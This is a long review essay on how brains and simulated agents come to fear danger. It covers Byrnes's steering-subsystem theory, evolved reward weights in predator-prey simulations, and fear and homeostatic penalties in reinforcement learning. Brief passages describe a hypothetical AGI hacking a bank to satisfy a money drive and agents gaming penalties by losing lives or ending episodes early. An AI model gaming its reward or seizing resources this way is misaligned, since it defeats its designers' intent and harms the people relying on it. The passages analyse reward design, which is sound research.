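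Newborn behavior could help settle this, but it is hard to interpret. Babies may stick out their tongues when an adult does, which looks like innate imitation. They also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so it may just be a reaction to anything interesting. Learning also starts early, and Byrnes calculates in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds.

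### Where is the border?

Byrnes's border between the learning and steering subsystems is hard to draw in places. He considers the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, largely a part of the cortex's learning machinery, but the atlases found many cell types in the region that contains both the thalamus and the hypothalamus. Chen and Macosko count the pallidum, which receives signals from the striatum, as part of the steering subsystem, while Byrnes includes only parts of it. He also admits that assigning a connection between the two subsystems to one side can be somewhat arbitrary.

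The steering subsystem also changes with experience. Male rodents that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a change in the hypothalamus, and rats that repeatedly run short of salt develop a stronger baseline appetite for it. Byrnes distinguishes such changes from learning from scratch because they alter a few specific settings, much as a video game keeps track of a player's health, whereas a learning algorithm might adjust millions of connections and would improve if it were larger.

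The mice that learned to ignore the looming disc are harder to classify. They needed the cortex to learn, but the change that suppressed their escape was in the vLGN, which is outside both the cortex and the striatum. Byrnes could call this another adjustable setting, and that may be correct. But if any learning outside the learning subsystem can count as a setting, the subsystem's border becomes hard to test.

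In Zambetti's study of foraging rats, inactivating part of the amygdala abolished the rats' fear of a model owl. This raises a similar problem, because an innate fear of owls shouldn't depend on the amygdala if the amygdala learns from scratch. The result isn't decisive, because the rats had lived long enough for their amygdalas to learn something relevant, such as what usually happens before a fright. Repeating the test in much younger rats would be more informative.

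### What nobody has traced

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he isn't certain that the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus itself, and he offers several possible locations for the predictors. He thinks the predictors' teaching signals probably arrive as dopamine, through cells at the edge of a midbrain area, but he doesn't know whether the signals carry the correct answer or only the error.

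In Asterisk, Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly may require large projects to map the brain. He told Patel that it's hard to say what the next experiment should be, which makes the theory unattractive to academic researchers who need to publish.

One part of Byrnes's proposal could be tested in mice. Researchers could block the signal from an inherited startle circuit to its supposed predictor while leaving the startle intact. If Byrnes is right, the mice should still react to the original cue but not to new cues that come before it. But researchers would first have to find the connection between the circuit and the predictor.

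### Three kinds of drive for an artificial mind

Byrnes expects that designers of a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, would have to give it a steering subsystem. He sorts the drives they could install into three groups.

Some drives would be necessary for the AI to become intelligent at all, and curiosity is his main candidate. An experienced AI can work out that exploring is useful, but one that knows nothing needs a reason to start. Curiosity alone might lead it to study patterns in clouds forever, so it may also need a drive to attend to people and speech. Human newborns seem to have a similar bias towards faces. Designers might be able to switch these drives off later.

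Byrnes argues that other human drives, such as pain, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the social instincts, aren't necessary for intelligence. He points out that some people with very unusual social instincts, including high-functioning sociopaths, can still make elaborate plans and understand science. He expects AGI to lack these drives unless designers work out how they operate and choose to include them, so it could learn everything people know about fear without being afraid of anything.

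Designers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes thinks this would be easy to write and would work until the AI became capable enough to hack the bank. Another such drive would be to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to implement it. Part of the difficulty is that, as in the spider example, a predictor can learn to recognise the supervisor's approval only if some simpler signal marks examples of it. The programmer might use a smile or a click on a button, but people also smile out of politeness and click by mistake, and the AI would learn from those examples too.

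## Evolving fear as a reward signal in simulated animals

A programmer who doesn't know which drives would work can evolve them in simulation. The programmer gives many simulated animals slightly different drives, lets them live and breed, and sees which drives are common after hundreds of generations. Researchers have studied the origin of reward functions this way since the early 1990s, and Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya recently applied the method to fear of predators.

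### Two nested loops

These simulations run one loop inside another. In the inner loop, an animal's reward function is fixed for life, and the animal uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that gets more reward. In the outer loop, animals that survive and breed pass on their reward functions with small random changes, so selection changes what counts as good or bad over generations.

Offspring need not inherit what their parents learned. A simulated prey animal might inherit a penalty for seeing a predator, but it would have to learn for itself that turning and moving away stops the penalty.

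Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain why learning alone can't supply the reward function. An animal that learns needs some way to evaluate the results. Learning that evaluation would require another evaluation to guide it, and so on without end, unless at least one is innate.

### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could also steer evolution, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learn. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated this Baldwin effect with a very simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*.

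Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network was useful only if all 20 were right. For each connection, a gene specified that it was present or absent, or left a switch for the organism to set. The organism tried random switch settings until it found the right combination, which it then kept.

Without learning, evolution has to find one combination among 2²⁰, or about a million, and an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none. Suppose instead that an organism has 10 correct genes and 10 switches it can set by learning, with 1,000 tries. Each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the organism has about a 62% chance of finding the answer during its life. With 12 correct genes and 8 switches, the chance rises to 98%. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would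 otherwise be useless. Hinton and Nowlan's populations solved the problem only with learning. Selection put little pressure on fixing the last few connections genetically, because an organism needs only a few tries to set them.

The Baldwin effect could help explain how a response that ancestors had to learn became innate. But Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is a poor model of learning about predators, because a wrong setting does not harm the organism, which can try again. The organism also has to recognise the right combination when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that this ability must come first, and Batali and Grundy object that the experimenters supplied it in the simulation.

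### Inherited goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let simulated agents evolve how they evaluate their situation. They asked whether animals could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. The agents lived among plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and each had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves, starting from inherited weights that learning then changed. The evaluation network used what the agent sensed to rate its situation with a single number, and this network's weights stayed fixed for the agent's life.

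Agents learned from changes in that number:

learning signal = present evaluation − previous evaluation

If a carnivore comes into view and the evaluation drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the signal is −0.4, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat the move it just made. An agent that inherited a network that rates carnivores highly would learn to approach them and would probably leave few offspring. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one.

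Their work was influential but hard to check, because they reported no learning rates, code or statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps with each type of agent, and recorded how long the agents took to die out.

| Type of agent | Average steps survived |
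|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning came first again, but only 60 steps ahead of learning alone. Evolution alone did slightly worse than moving at random. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules added about 202 steps, over three times the gain from adding evolution to learning. Evolution may have had too little time within the 2,000-step limit, so these results are weak evidence of what inherited goals can do over hundreds of generations.

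Batali and Grundy also objected that the original made the problem too easy for evolution, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these quantities determined which agents died and which bred. They built abstract worlds with 16 states and four actions, where nothing indicated which features mattered. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations. These evaluations also contained systematic distortions, some of which improved the agents' behaviour.

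### Why a useful reward can differ from fitness

It may seem odd that a distorted evaluation could be better than an accurate one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, offer a way to understand this. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across the environments it might face:

r* = the reward function *r* that maximises the average of F(h)

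Here *h* is the history of the learner's whole life when it learns from *r*, and F(h) is the resulting fitness. The learner receives only the rewards, never F(h).

In one experiment, an agent lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness increased by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, and the best one gave these rewards:

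| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness included some penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some agents with a stronger incentive to drink kept their thirst down but ate too little.

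Fear of predators could work the same way. Thirst did not directly reduce the agent's fitness, and seeing a hawk does not directly harm a mouse. A penalty for seeing the hawk could still teach the mouse to avoid being caught, although too large a penalty might keep it from feeding.

A reward can prepare an agent for something it has never experienced. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe agents that had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so by the time food appeared, the agents already knew where the boxes were and how to open them.

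Learning can work against evolution when the reward function omits something needed for reproduction. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that could decide when to mate. When the agents learned from a reward based only on energy, they lost interest in mating. Adding a fixed reward for mating solved the problem.

### Prey with four inherited weights

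Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let prey and predators evolve together, with this reward at each step:

reward = w_eat × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × nearness of prey + 0.1 × w_pred × nearness of predator

Effort and nearness range from 0 to 1. Nearness is based on the closest animal of that kind in view and reaches 1 on contact. The four weights are inherited. For a prey animal, a negative w_pred is the simulation's version of fear, and a positive w_prey is a liking for company. Predators use the same formula, but they eat prey.

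Suppose a prey animal has a w_pred of −20 and a w_eat of 5 (the 5 is made up). A predator at nearness 0.5 reduces the animal's reward by 1 point per step, so five steps at that distance cancel the reward from one item of food.

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, a newborn inherits its single parent's four reward weights, with random mutations, but none of its behaviour. It starts with a randomly connected neural network and has to learn how to move, so a fear can pass from parent to offspring only through the reward weights. By contrast, in *Habitats* (2026), a framework for evolving objectives, reward functions that survive a generation keep the policies they have trained, and only new ones start with an untrained policy.

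The world was a walled square with room for up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Food for the prey reappeared at random places, one item every two steps. A predator ate any prey that touched its mouth, a section of its front edge, and gained 60% of the prey's energy. Prey also died when they ran out of energy, and could die at random, with a risk that rose with age and hunger. They needed about 20 to 30 units of energy to breed, and each food item supplied one unit.

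The weights started close to zero, so the first animals had almost no likes or dislikes. Kanagawa and Doya ran each simulation with five random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a run. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps and produced between 473 and 501 generations of prey.

### Fear in some runs, company in others

In every run, the prey evolved to value food and movement. In three of the five runs, most prey also evolved a negative weight on seeing predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive weight, so seeing a predator rewarded them. The prey in those two runs also strongly valued company, which Kanagawa and Doya think may have replaced individual escape as a defence.

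Both strategies appeared in one of the runs where fear dominated. About halfway through that run, the prey split into two lineages. One mostly had a positive weight on predators and lived in larger groups. The other had a negative weight on both predators and company, spent more time alone, and turned away from predators more strongly. The two lineages coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful one became larger.

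Kanagawa and Doya then varied the width of the predators' mouths and the food supply. In a separate test, they replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls.

| Setting | Runs used | Average prey | Average predators | Weight on seeing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mouths | 5 | 398 | 23 | Least negative |
| Medium mouths, normal food | 5 of 5 | 349 | 23 | Negative in 3 runs, positive in 2 |
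| Large mouths | 5 of 6 | 331 | 22 | Most negative |
| Less food | 5 of 6 | 375 | 19 | Similar to normal food |
| More food | 5 of 13 | 342 | 25 | Mostly positive |
| Pitfalls, no predators | 5 of 7 | 424 | none | Positive in all 5 |

Wider predator mouths strengthened the prey's fear and their liking for company. Extra food weakened fear, even though it increased the number of predators. The two changes differ in that wider mouths make each encounter more dangerous, while extra predators mainly make encounters more frequent. In the population model by Bishop and colleagues, more dangerous encounters favoured innate fear and more frequent ones favoured learned fear. The similarity between the two models' results may be a coincidence, because Kanagawa and Doya's prey cannot acquire a new fear from an attack.

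When predators had large mouths, they evolved a positive reward weight on eating in only one of the five runs. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that less greedy predators avoid wiping out their prey. But a predator that holds back leaves more prey for its rivals, so it's unclear why selection between individuals would favour restraint. A simpler possibility is that predators with large mouths caught enough prey just by moving around.

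### How far five runs can go

The three-to-two split is weak evidence that fear usually evolves, since five tosses of a fair coin give at least three heads half the time. The comparisons between settings use thousands of animals born after 9 million steps, but animals in the same run are relatives. If one ancestor had a strong fear by chance, many of its descendants will have it too, so the number of independent observations per setting is much closer to five than to thousands.

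Extinctions may also make the surviving runs unrepresentative, because populations with certain weights may be more likely to collapse. In the setting with extra food, Kanagawa and Doya could use only 5 of 13 runs. In the large-mouth run they excluded, the prey's average weight on predators fell suddenly just before the predators died out, which suggests that many of the prey attracted to predators had been eaten.

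The sensors also make it harder to tell what the fearful prey learned. They cover only a 120-degree arc in front of the animal, so a prey animal can end the penalty by turning its back on the predator. Kanagawa and Doya measured avoidance by how sharply prey turned when a predator was close. Turning away can begin an escape if the animal keeps moving, and these prey did find movement rewarding. But prey that turned around and stood still would avoid the penalty just as well.

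### Why the pitfalls are a poor comparison

The pitfall experiment tested whether fear evolves only in response to dangers that hunt. An agent that hit a pitfall lost 10 units of energy. In all five runs where the population survived, the weight on seeing pitfalls became positive, so the agents evolved an attraction to them. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that predators' hunting movements, lethality and population growth strengthen the pressure to evolve fear.

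Any of these could matter, but the test changed too many things at once to show which did. Pitfalls, unlike predators, stayed still. Touching a predator's mouth was always fatal, but a well-fed agent could survive hitting a pitfall, and some agents survived three or four collisions. Food also gathered around the pitfalls, probably because agents ate less of it there. A pitfall therefore signaled food as well as danger, and approaching one could be worth the risk. Many agents died close to the pitfalls, apparently while foraging.

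Separating these explanations would take more experiments. One could use stationary pitfalls that kill on contact, and another could use moving objects that take only 10 units of energy. Both would need to keep food from collecting around the danger. The positions of the pitfalls should also vary between seeds, because Kanagawa and Doya used the same layout for every seed. The current result shows that selection can favour an attraction to a survivable danger when food lies nearby, but it does not show how much the movement of predators contributes to fear.

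The reward formula also has no term for damage, which affects the pitfall test. An agent that loses 10 units of energy can sense the drop, because energy is one of its network's inputs, but its reward doesn't change, so it has nothing like pain to learn from. An animal with an inherited aversion to injury could learn to avoid pitfalls after one or two falls, and might not need an innate fear of seeing them. Adding a fifth inherited weight, on energy lost, would show whether evolution favours pain, fear of a visible danger, or both.

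### Can animals learn from death?

Kanagawa and Doya argue in their introduction that prey need an innate fear of predators to survive because individuals can't learn from death. Their simulation has this inability to learn from death built in. When a predator eats a prey animal, the animal's neural network disappears too, and the surviving prey receive no signal about the death. The simulation therefore can't test whether individuals could learn from death.

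The simulation does test whether prey need innate fear, and in this world they don't. In two of the five runs, most prey found predators attractive, yet their populations lasted for hundreds of generations. Such prey could survive because they only have to avoid being eaten until they breed, and living in a group may have protected them for that long. Whether the same is true of real animals depends on how closely their predators resemble the simulated ones.

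Where fear evolved, the simulation shows how deaths can shape a drive even though no individual can learn from its own death. Prey with an unhelpful weight die earlier and leave fewer offspring, so the weight becomes rarer. A survivor with a negative weight receives a penalty every time it sees a predator, even if the predator never touches it, so it can learn from dozens of harmless sightings.

The inherited fear doesn't protect a newborn, though, because the prey updated their networks only after each batch of 1,024 steps. Until the first update, a newborn with a strong fear of predators moves no more sensibly than one without it. A generation lasted about 21,000 steps on average. Unlike the mouse under the looming disc, Kanagawa and Doya's prey inherit only the signal that could teach them to escape, so the simulation can't show whether evolution would favour a ready-made response if one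 were available.

The prey also didn't have to evolve a way to recognise predators, because Kanagawa and Doya gave them separate sensor readings for predators and for other prey. Evolution only had to set the sign and size of one number. In a real animal, something must first produce a detector for looming shapes or the smell of a fox. The simulation also avoids the problem of information inaccessibility, because the predator signal has a fixed place in the reward formula and doesn't depend on anything the animal learns.

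### Other ways to evolve a reward

Survivors can learn from death if other animals' deaths are part of their reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes giving each agent +1 for every birth in the population and −1 for every death, multiplied by the fraction of genes it shares with the other agent. If a relative with 75% of the same genes dies, the agent receives −0.75. This resembles the −1,000 that Lindström and colleagues gave to animals that saw another die, except that relatives count for more. The agent still can't learn from its own death, but it might learn to avoid whatever killed its siblings. An animal using this reward would need to recognize its relatives and know whether they had died.

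Rewards could also change during an animal's or agent's life. Kanagawa and Doya's weights stay fixed from birth, but mice rarely flee a looming disc at 16 days old and often do at 28 days. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evolves reward schedules that change as an agent develops. Its agents learn to find keys and unlock doors in small grid worlds without predators, but the same method could help study when in life a fear should begin. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey tests an algorithm that keeps updating the reward function as conditions change in a simulated ecosystem.

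Engineers now use the outer loop to design rewards for robots and other machines, with language models replacing random mutation. In *R²E* (2026), a language model combines parts of the two best reward functions found so far into a new one. *EvoNav* (2026) does something similar for robot navigation, for example by combining the safety features of one reward function with the efficiency features of another. These methods can make larger and better-informed changes than Kanagawa and Doya's mutations, which only raise or lower four numbers. But they also rely on engineers to define success, whereas rewards in a population of prey change only because some animals leave more offspring than others.

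## Building threat signals and drives into reinforcement-learning agents

Most engineers write an agent's reward function by hand instead of evolving it. If they train the agent in a simulation, it can learn from its own death, which no animal can do. When a simulated car hits a wall, the program returns the car to the start but keeps the neural network that was driving it and a record of the crash. The agent may die thousands of times before it drives sensibly, but each death wastes only computing time.

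A physical robot can rarely learn this way. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that breaking a safety rule is harmless in simulation but may damage a real robot or its surroundings, or hurt people. Engineers can train the policy in simulation first and then copy it to the robot, but this helps only with dangers that somebody put into the simulator.

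### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The risky route gives a reward of 2 per pass but destroys the robot on 2% of passes. The safe route gives a reward of 1 per pass and never destroys it.

Reinforcement-learning agents usually discount the future. They multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step they have to wait for it. If the robot always takes the same route, the total value of each is:

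safe route: 1 / (1 − γ)

risky route: 2 / (1 − 0.98γ)

The 0.98 appears because the robot collects later rewards only if it survives.

| Discount factor | Value of risky route | Value of safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 10 |

The far-sighted robot takes the safe route, and the short-sighted one takes the risky route, where a robot lasts 50 passes on average. The short-sighted robot's choice is correct for its discount factor of 0.9, which reduces a reward 50 passes away to about half of one percent of its undiscounted value. The two routes have equal value at a discount factor of about 0.98.

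A designer can correct the short-sighted robot by subtracting a penalty for each risky pass. The risky route is then worth (2 − penalty) / 0.118, which falls below 10 once the penalty exceeds 0.82. A penalty of 41 for being destroyed would have the same average effect, since 2% of 41 is 0.82. But the robot would receive that penalty only when it was destroyed, whereas it receives the smaller one on every risky pass, even if it has never had an accident.

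These values also assume that the robot knows about the 2% risk. A simulated agent can discover it over many resets. But a single physical robot that learns from its own passes has survived every pass so far, like the antelope at the crocodile's waterhole. It has received 2 each time, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it would value the risky route at 200, twice as much as the safe one.

### Intrinsic fear

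A reinforcement-learning agent may forget how to avoid a catastrophe, even after experiencing it many times. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Such a network often trains on its recent experiences. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, no new examples occur and the old ones drop out of its training data. Its estimates then drift until it makes the same mistake again. Increasing the penalty for catastrophes doesn't solve this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

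Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe is near. The program has to recognise a catastrophe only after it has happened. It then files the last few states before it in a danger memory and the earlier ones in a safe memory. The number of states that count as dangerous is called the fear radius. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both memories and never loses its danger examples. Its output, between 0 and 1, reduces the value that the main network learns:

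target value = reward + value of the best next action − fear factor × predicted danger

This is the penalty from the two-route example, except that the agent learns where to apply it.

One test was the game Adventure Seeker, in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but falls off and dies if it goes too far. An ordinary network soon learned to turn back near the top, but later climbed every time. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

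The fear radius mattered a great deal. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. On bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to prevent the fall. When they used a radius of 20, the model often gave predictions between 0.1 and 0.5 on successful runs, which were probably more informative to the agent than a late warning.

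The results on Atari games were mixed. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary network never scored, while the network with a fear penalty learned quickly. In Asteroids, the penalty led to higher scores and fewer deaths. In Seaquest, it led to higher scores but about as many deaths as before, perhaps because the agent had found a way to score more points by losing lives. Any finite penalty allows this if the points gained outweigh it.

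There is a mathematical limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, then an accurate fear model reduces the average reward per step by at most the fear factor times ε. With the fear factor of 0.5 from the Atari games and an ε of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With the factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker and the same ε, it could reach 0.4.

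The guarantee is therefore weak for jobs that must be done close to danger. Lipton and colleagues' own example of a robot barber seems to be such a job, because going slightly past the closest safe shave would be catastrophic.

Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also makes the fear model overestimate rare dangers, which is safer than underestimating them when the danger is lethal. Suppose the model was trained only on the risky route, with one state per pass. Half of its training examples are labelled dangerous, so it will predict a danger of about 0.5 when the true figure is 0.02. A fear factor of 1.7 would then be enough to keep the short-sighted robot off that route, whereas an accurate model would need a factor above 41.

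The method still needs catastrophes to learn from. It stops an agent from repeating a catastrophic mistake, so it is useful only if the agent can survive making that mistake once.

### Fear from other agents' examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to remove that requirement by using examples of danger. They recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the danger within three steps, and 38 in which it moved anywhere else. A network with a memory compares the learner's latest steps with these recordings. If the steps resemble the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold, the learner receives a negative reward. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to a parent's warning. The method also resembles the use of videotapes to teach Cook and Mineka's monkeys to fear snakes, although this network has no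 inherited bias towards any particular danger.

The test used a simulated world called Sidewalk, where the agent has to reach a goal without walking into the street. Stepping into the street kills the agent and ends the episode but carries no penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct signal that it has died. Episodes last up to 150 steps.

| Agent | Average steps | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
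| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Older method, fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |

At low and middle thresholds, the agents survived longer but almost never reached the goal. An agent can survive longer than others just by staying away from the street, without making progress toward the goal. Methods that start from a known good policy average 0.769 on the same task. The paper's abstract says the agent can "solve" such environments, but these averages don't support that claim.

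The older method performed worse than having no fear signal at all. Its penalty never fully disappeared and averaged about half a point per step, so an agent could limit its losses by ending the episode early. The two-route robot would respond the same way if a badly designed fear signal subtracted 3 from every pass on either route. At a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route would be worth −200 and the risky one −34, so the robot would choose the risky route because destruction would end the penalties. The fear penalty has to fall when the agent does something safer, or the agent will learn to escape it by dying.

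### A reward from a driver's pulse

Instead of describing danger, a designer can copy people's reactions to it. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the fact that a frightened person's body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which makes the pulse in the finger smaller. Four licensed drivers steered a car through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes each while a sensor recorded this. A neural network then learned to predict the size of the pulse from the view ahead, and its prediction became part of the reward:

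reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse size

A large pulse indicates a calm driver, so the car receives more reward in places where a person would feel calm. The weight *w* sets how much the task counts toward the total reward.

In one recording, the pulse began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. It can also shrink when no collision follows, so a car that learns from this signal can learn from near misses. Prey that inherit an aversion to something that happens in both failed and successful attacks can do the same.

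Cars with a *w* of about 0.25 learned faster than cars with the task reward alone and went longer before a collision. When the task reward had too little weight, the car avoided collisions by barely moving. McDuff and Kapoor also raised *w* from zero in the first episode towards one, so that the car learned first to avoid crashes and then to go fast. This made its episodes even longer.

The car did less well when McDuff and Kapoor replaced the network with a reward based on the distance to the wall, which suggests that the network had learned more than that distance. They think the drivers also reacted to things like turning too fast.

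The driving results came from the model of just one driver, whose pulse the network had predicted least accurately, though McDuff and Kapoor report similar data from the others. The approach is also limited to dangers that alarm people, so a driver's pulse won't reveal that a robot's motor is overheating.

### Keeping a body near its set points

For overheating, the robot needs a reward that depends on its own condition. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's body by a list of variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal value called its set point. The animal's drive is its overall distance from these set points, and an event is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

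reward = drive before − drive after

If a robot's battery is 40 units below its set point and its drive equals that distance, a charge of 20 units gives a reward of 20, and so does the next one. Keramati and Gutkin allow large deviations to count for more. If the drive is the square of the distance, the first charge gives a reward of 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 and the second only 400. Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal for the same reason.

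This definition has a neat consequence. Add up the discounted rewards over time and most of the drives cancel in pairs, leaving:

total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

An agent that maximizes reward therefore also keeps its body as close to the set points as possible, as long as it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, its total reward depends only on where it starts and ends. For example, suppose two robots start 10 units from their set point. One goes straight there and earns 10. The other drifts to 30 units away before returning, and also earns −20 + 30 = 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second earns only −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount rewards.

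Such an agent can also learn to counteract a disturbance before it happens. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature after each injection became smaller. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agents learned the same response because it kept them closer to their set point.

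If damage is one of the variables, a bite counts as a punishment and the agent can learn to avoid whatever comes before bites. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey had no such signal when they hit pitfalls. But a hawk overhead changes nothing in the agent's body, so the agent has to be hurt at least once before it can learn to avoid hawks. The formula also has no term for death. It treats an empty battery as just far from full, although a robot with an empty battery may never get back to its charger.

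*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of this work, suggests using it in autonomous robots. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) lists variables that such a robot could regulate, including energy, heat and motor strain, and adds a weighted penalty when they leave their preferred ranges. It argues that this may stop task success from making up for a serious internal failure. A weighted penalty can't guarantee that, because a large enough task reward will outweigh it unless the penalty grows without limit.

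In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that the robots would have to look after. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which draws on their proposal, defines vulnerability as a feedback loop in which the state of an agent's body affects the agent's ability to maintain it. For example, a robot that slows down when its battery is low takes longer to reach its charger.

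Making a robot more fragile could help it learn, though whether a machine should have so much to lose is a separate question. The robot on the risky route works perfectly until the trip that destroys it, so it gets no warning. A robot that overheats or slows down as its condition worsens gets a signal while it can still turn back. This works only for gradual damage, not for sudden damage such as a fall from a cliff.

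### A Pavlovian guard during learning

All these designs add fear or pain to the same score as the reward, so a big enough reward can cancel an injury. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, keep a separate memory of pain. One part of their agent learns the value of each action in the ordinary way. Another part learns, by Pavlovian conditioning, how much pain to expect in each place, and pushes the agent towards withdrawing. The agent prefers actions with higher scores:

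score for withdrawing = (1 − ω) × learned value + ω × expected pain

score for any other action = (1 − ω) × learned value

The weight ω sets the strength of the Pavlovian bias. Suppose going forward has a learned value of 0.6, withdrawing has 0.2, and the expected pain is 0.5. With ω at 0.1, the scores are 0.54 for going forward and 0.23 for withdrawing. With ω at 0.5, they are 0.30 and 0.35, so the agent now favours withdrawing, although the learned values have not changed.

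Mahajan and colleagues let ω rise and fall with the agent's recent surprise, measured as the average size of its prediction errors. The agent is therefore cautious in an unpredictable place and becomes less cautious as it learns what to expect.

They tested this on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each painful square. Over 1,000 episodes, a fixed ω of 0.5 led to less pain than 0.1 or 0.9, but the agent took more steps to reach the goal than with a weaker bias. An ω of 0.9 did badly on both pain and steps, because the agent lost track of the goal and kept wandering. The flexible agent suffered nearly as little pain as the agent with a fixed ω of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 because its moves went wrong 10% of the time, so some surprise always remained.

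A strong, constant bias also limits what the agent learns. In a T-shaped maze, one side held a reward of 0.1 and the other held a reward of 1 behind squares that gave at least 0.5 in pain. An agent without the bias visited both sides about equally often. As the bias grew, the agent visited the painful side less, and knowledge of the larger reward did not spread back to the squares leading to it. Solomon's dogs similarly kept jumping and never discovered that the shocks had stopped.

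Mahajan and colleagues then looked for a flexible bias in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers had to touch a jellyfish or pull back from it, and the wrong choice usually brought an electric shock. During the first half of the experiment, two of the four kinds of jellyfish gave shocks at random, whatever the person did. Direct tests of choices and reaction times found no statistically significant effects, but when the researchers fitted several models to the data, the one with a flexible bias fitted best. This is modest evidence. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so anything else that fades with practice could produce much the same pattern as a flexible bias.

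The design has some gaps as a safeguard for a real robot. The agent on the grid knew how to withdraw because it had practised in the same environment with only punishments. Its expected pain and its surprise both started at zero, so it had no caution until something happened. A designer could start with a high ω instead, but ω would fall on the risky route. Each pass gives the robot the reward of 2 that it expects, so its surprise fades and it becomes less cautious before the first big surprise, which destroys it.

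### Constraints that veto actions

Engineers can also set a limit on safety violations instead of weighing them against reward. In this constrained problem, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward while staying within the limit. If the limit is a 10% total chance of destruction, the short-sighted robot will take the risky route five times, which carries a 9.6% chance. If the limit is zero, the robot has to take the safe route, however much reward the risky one offers.

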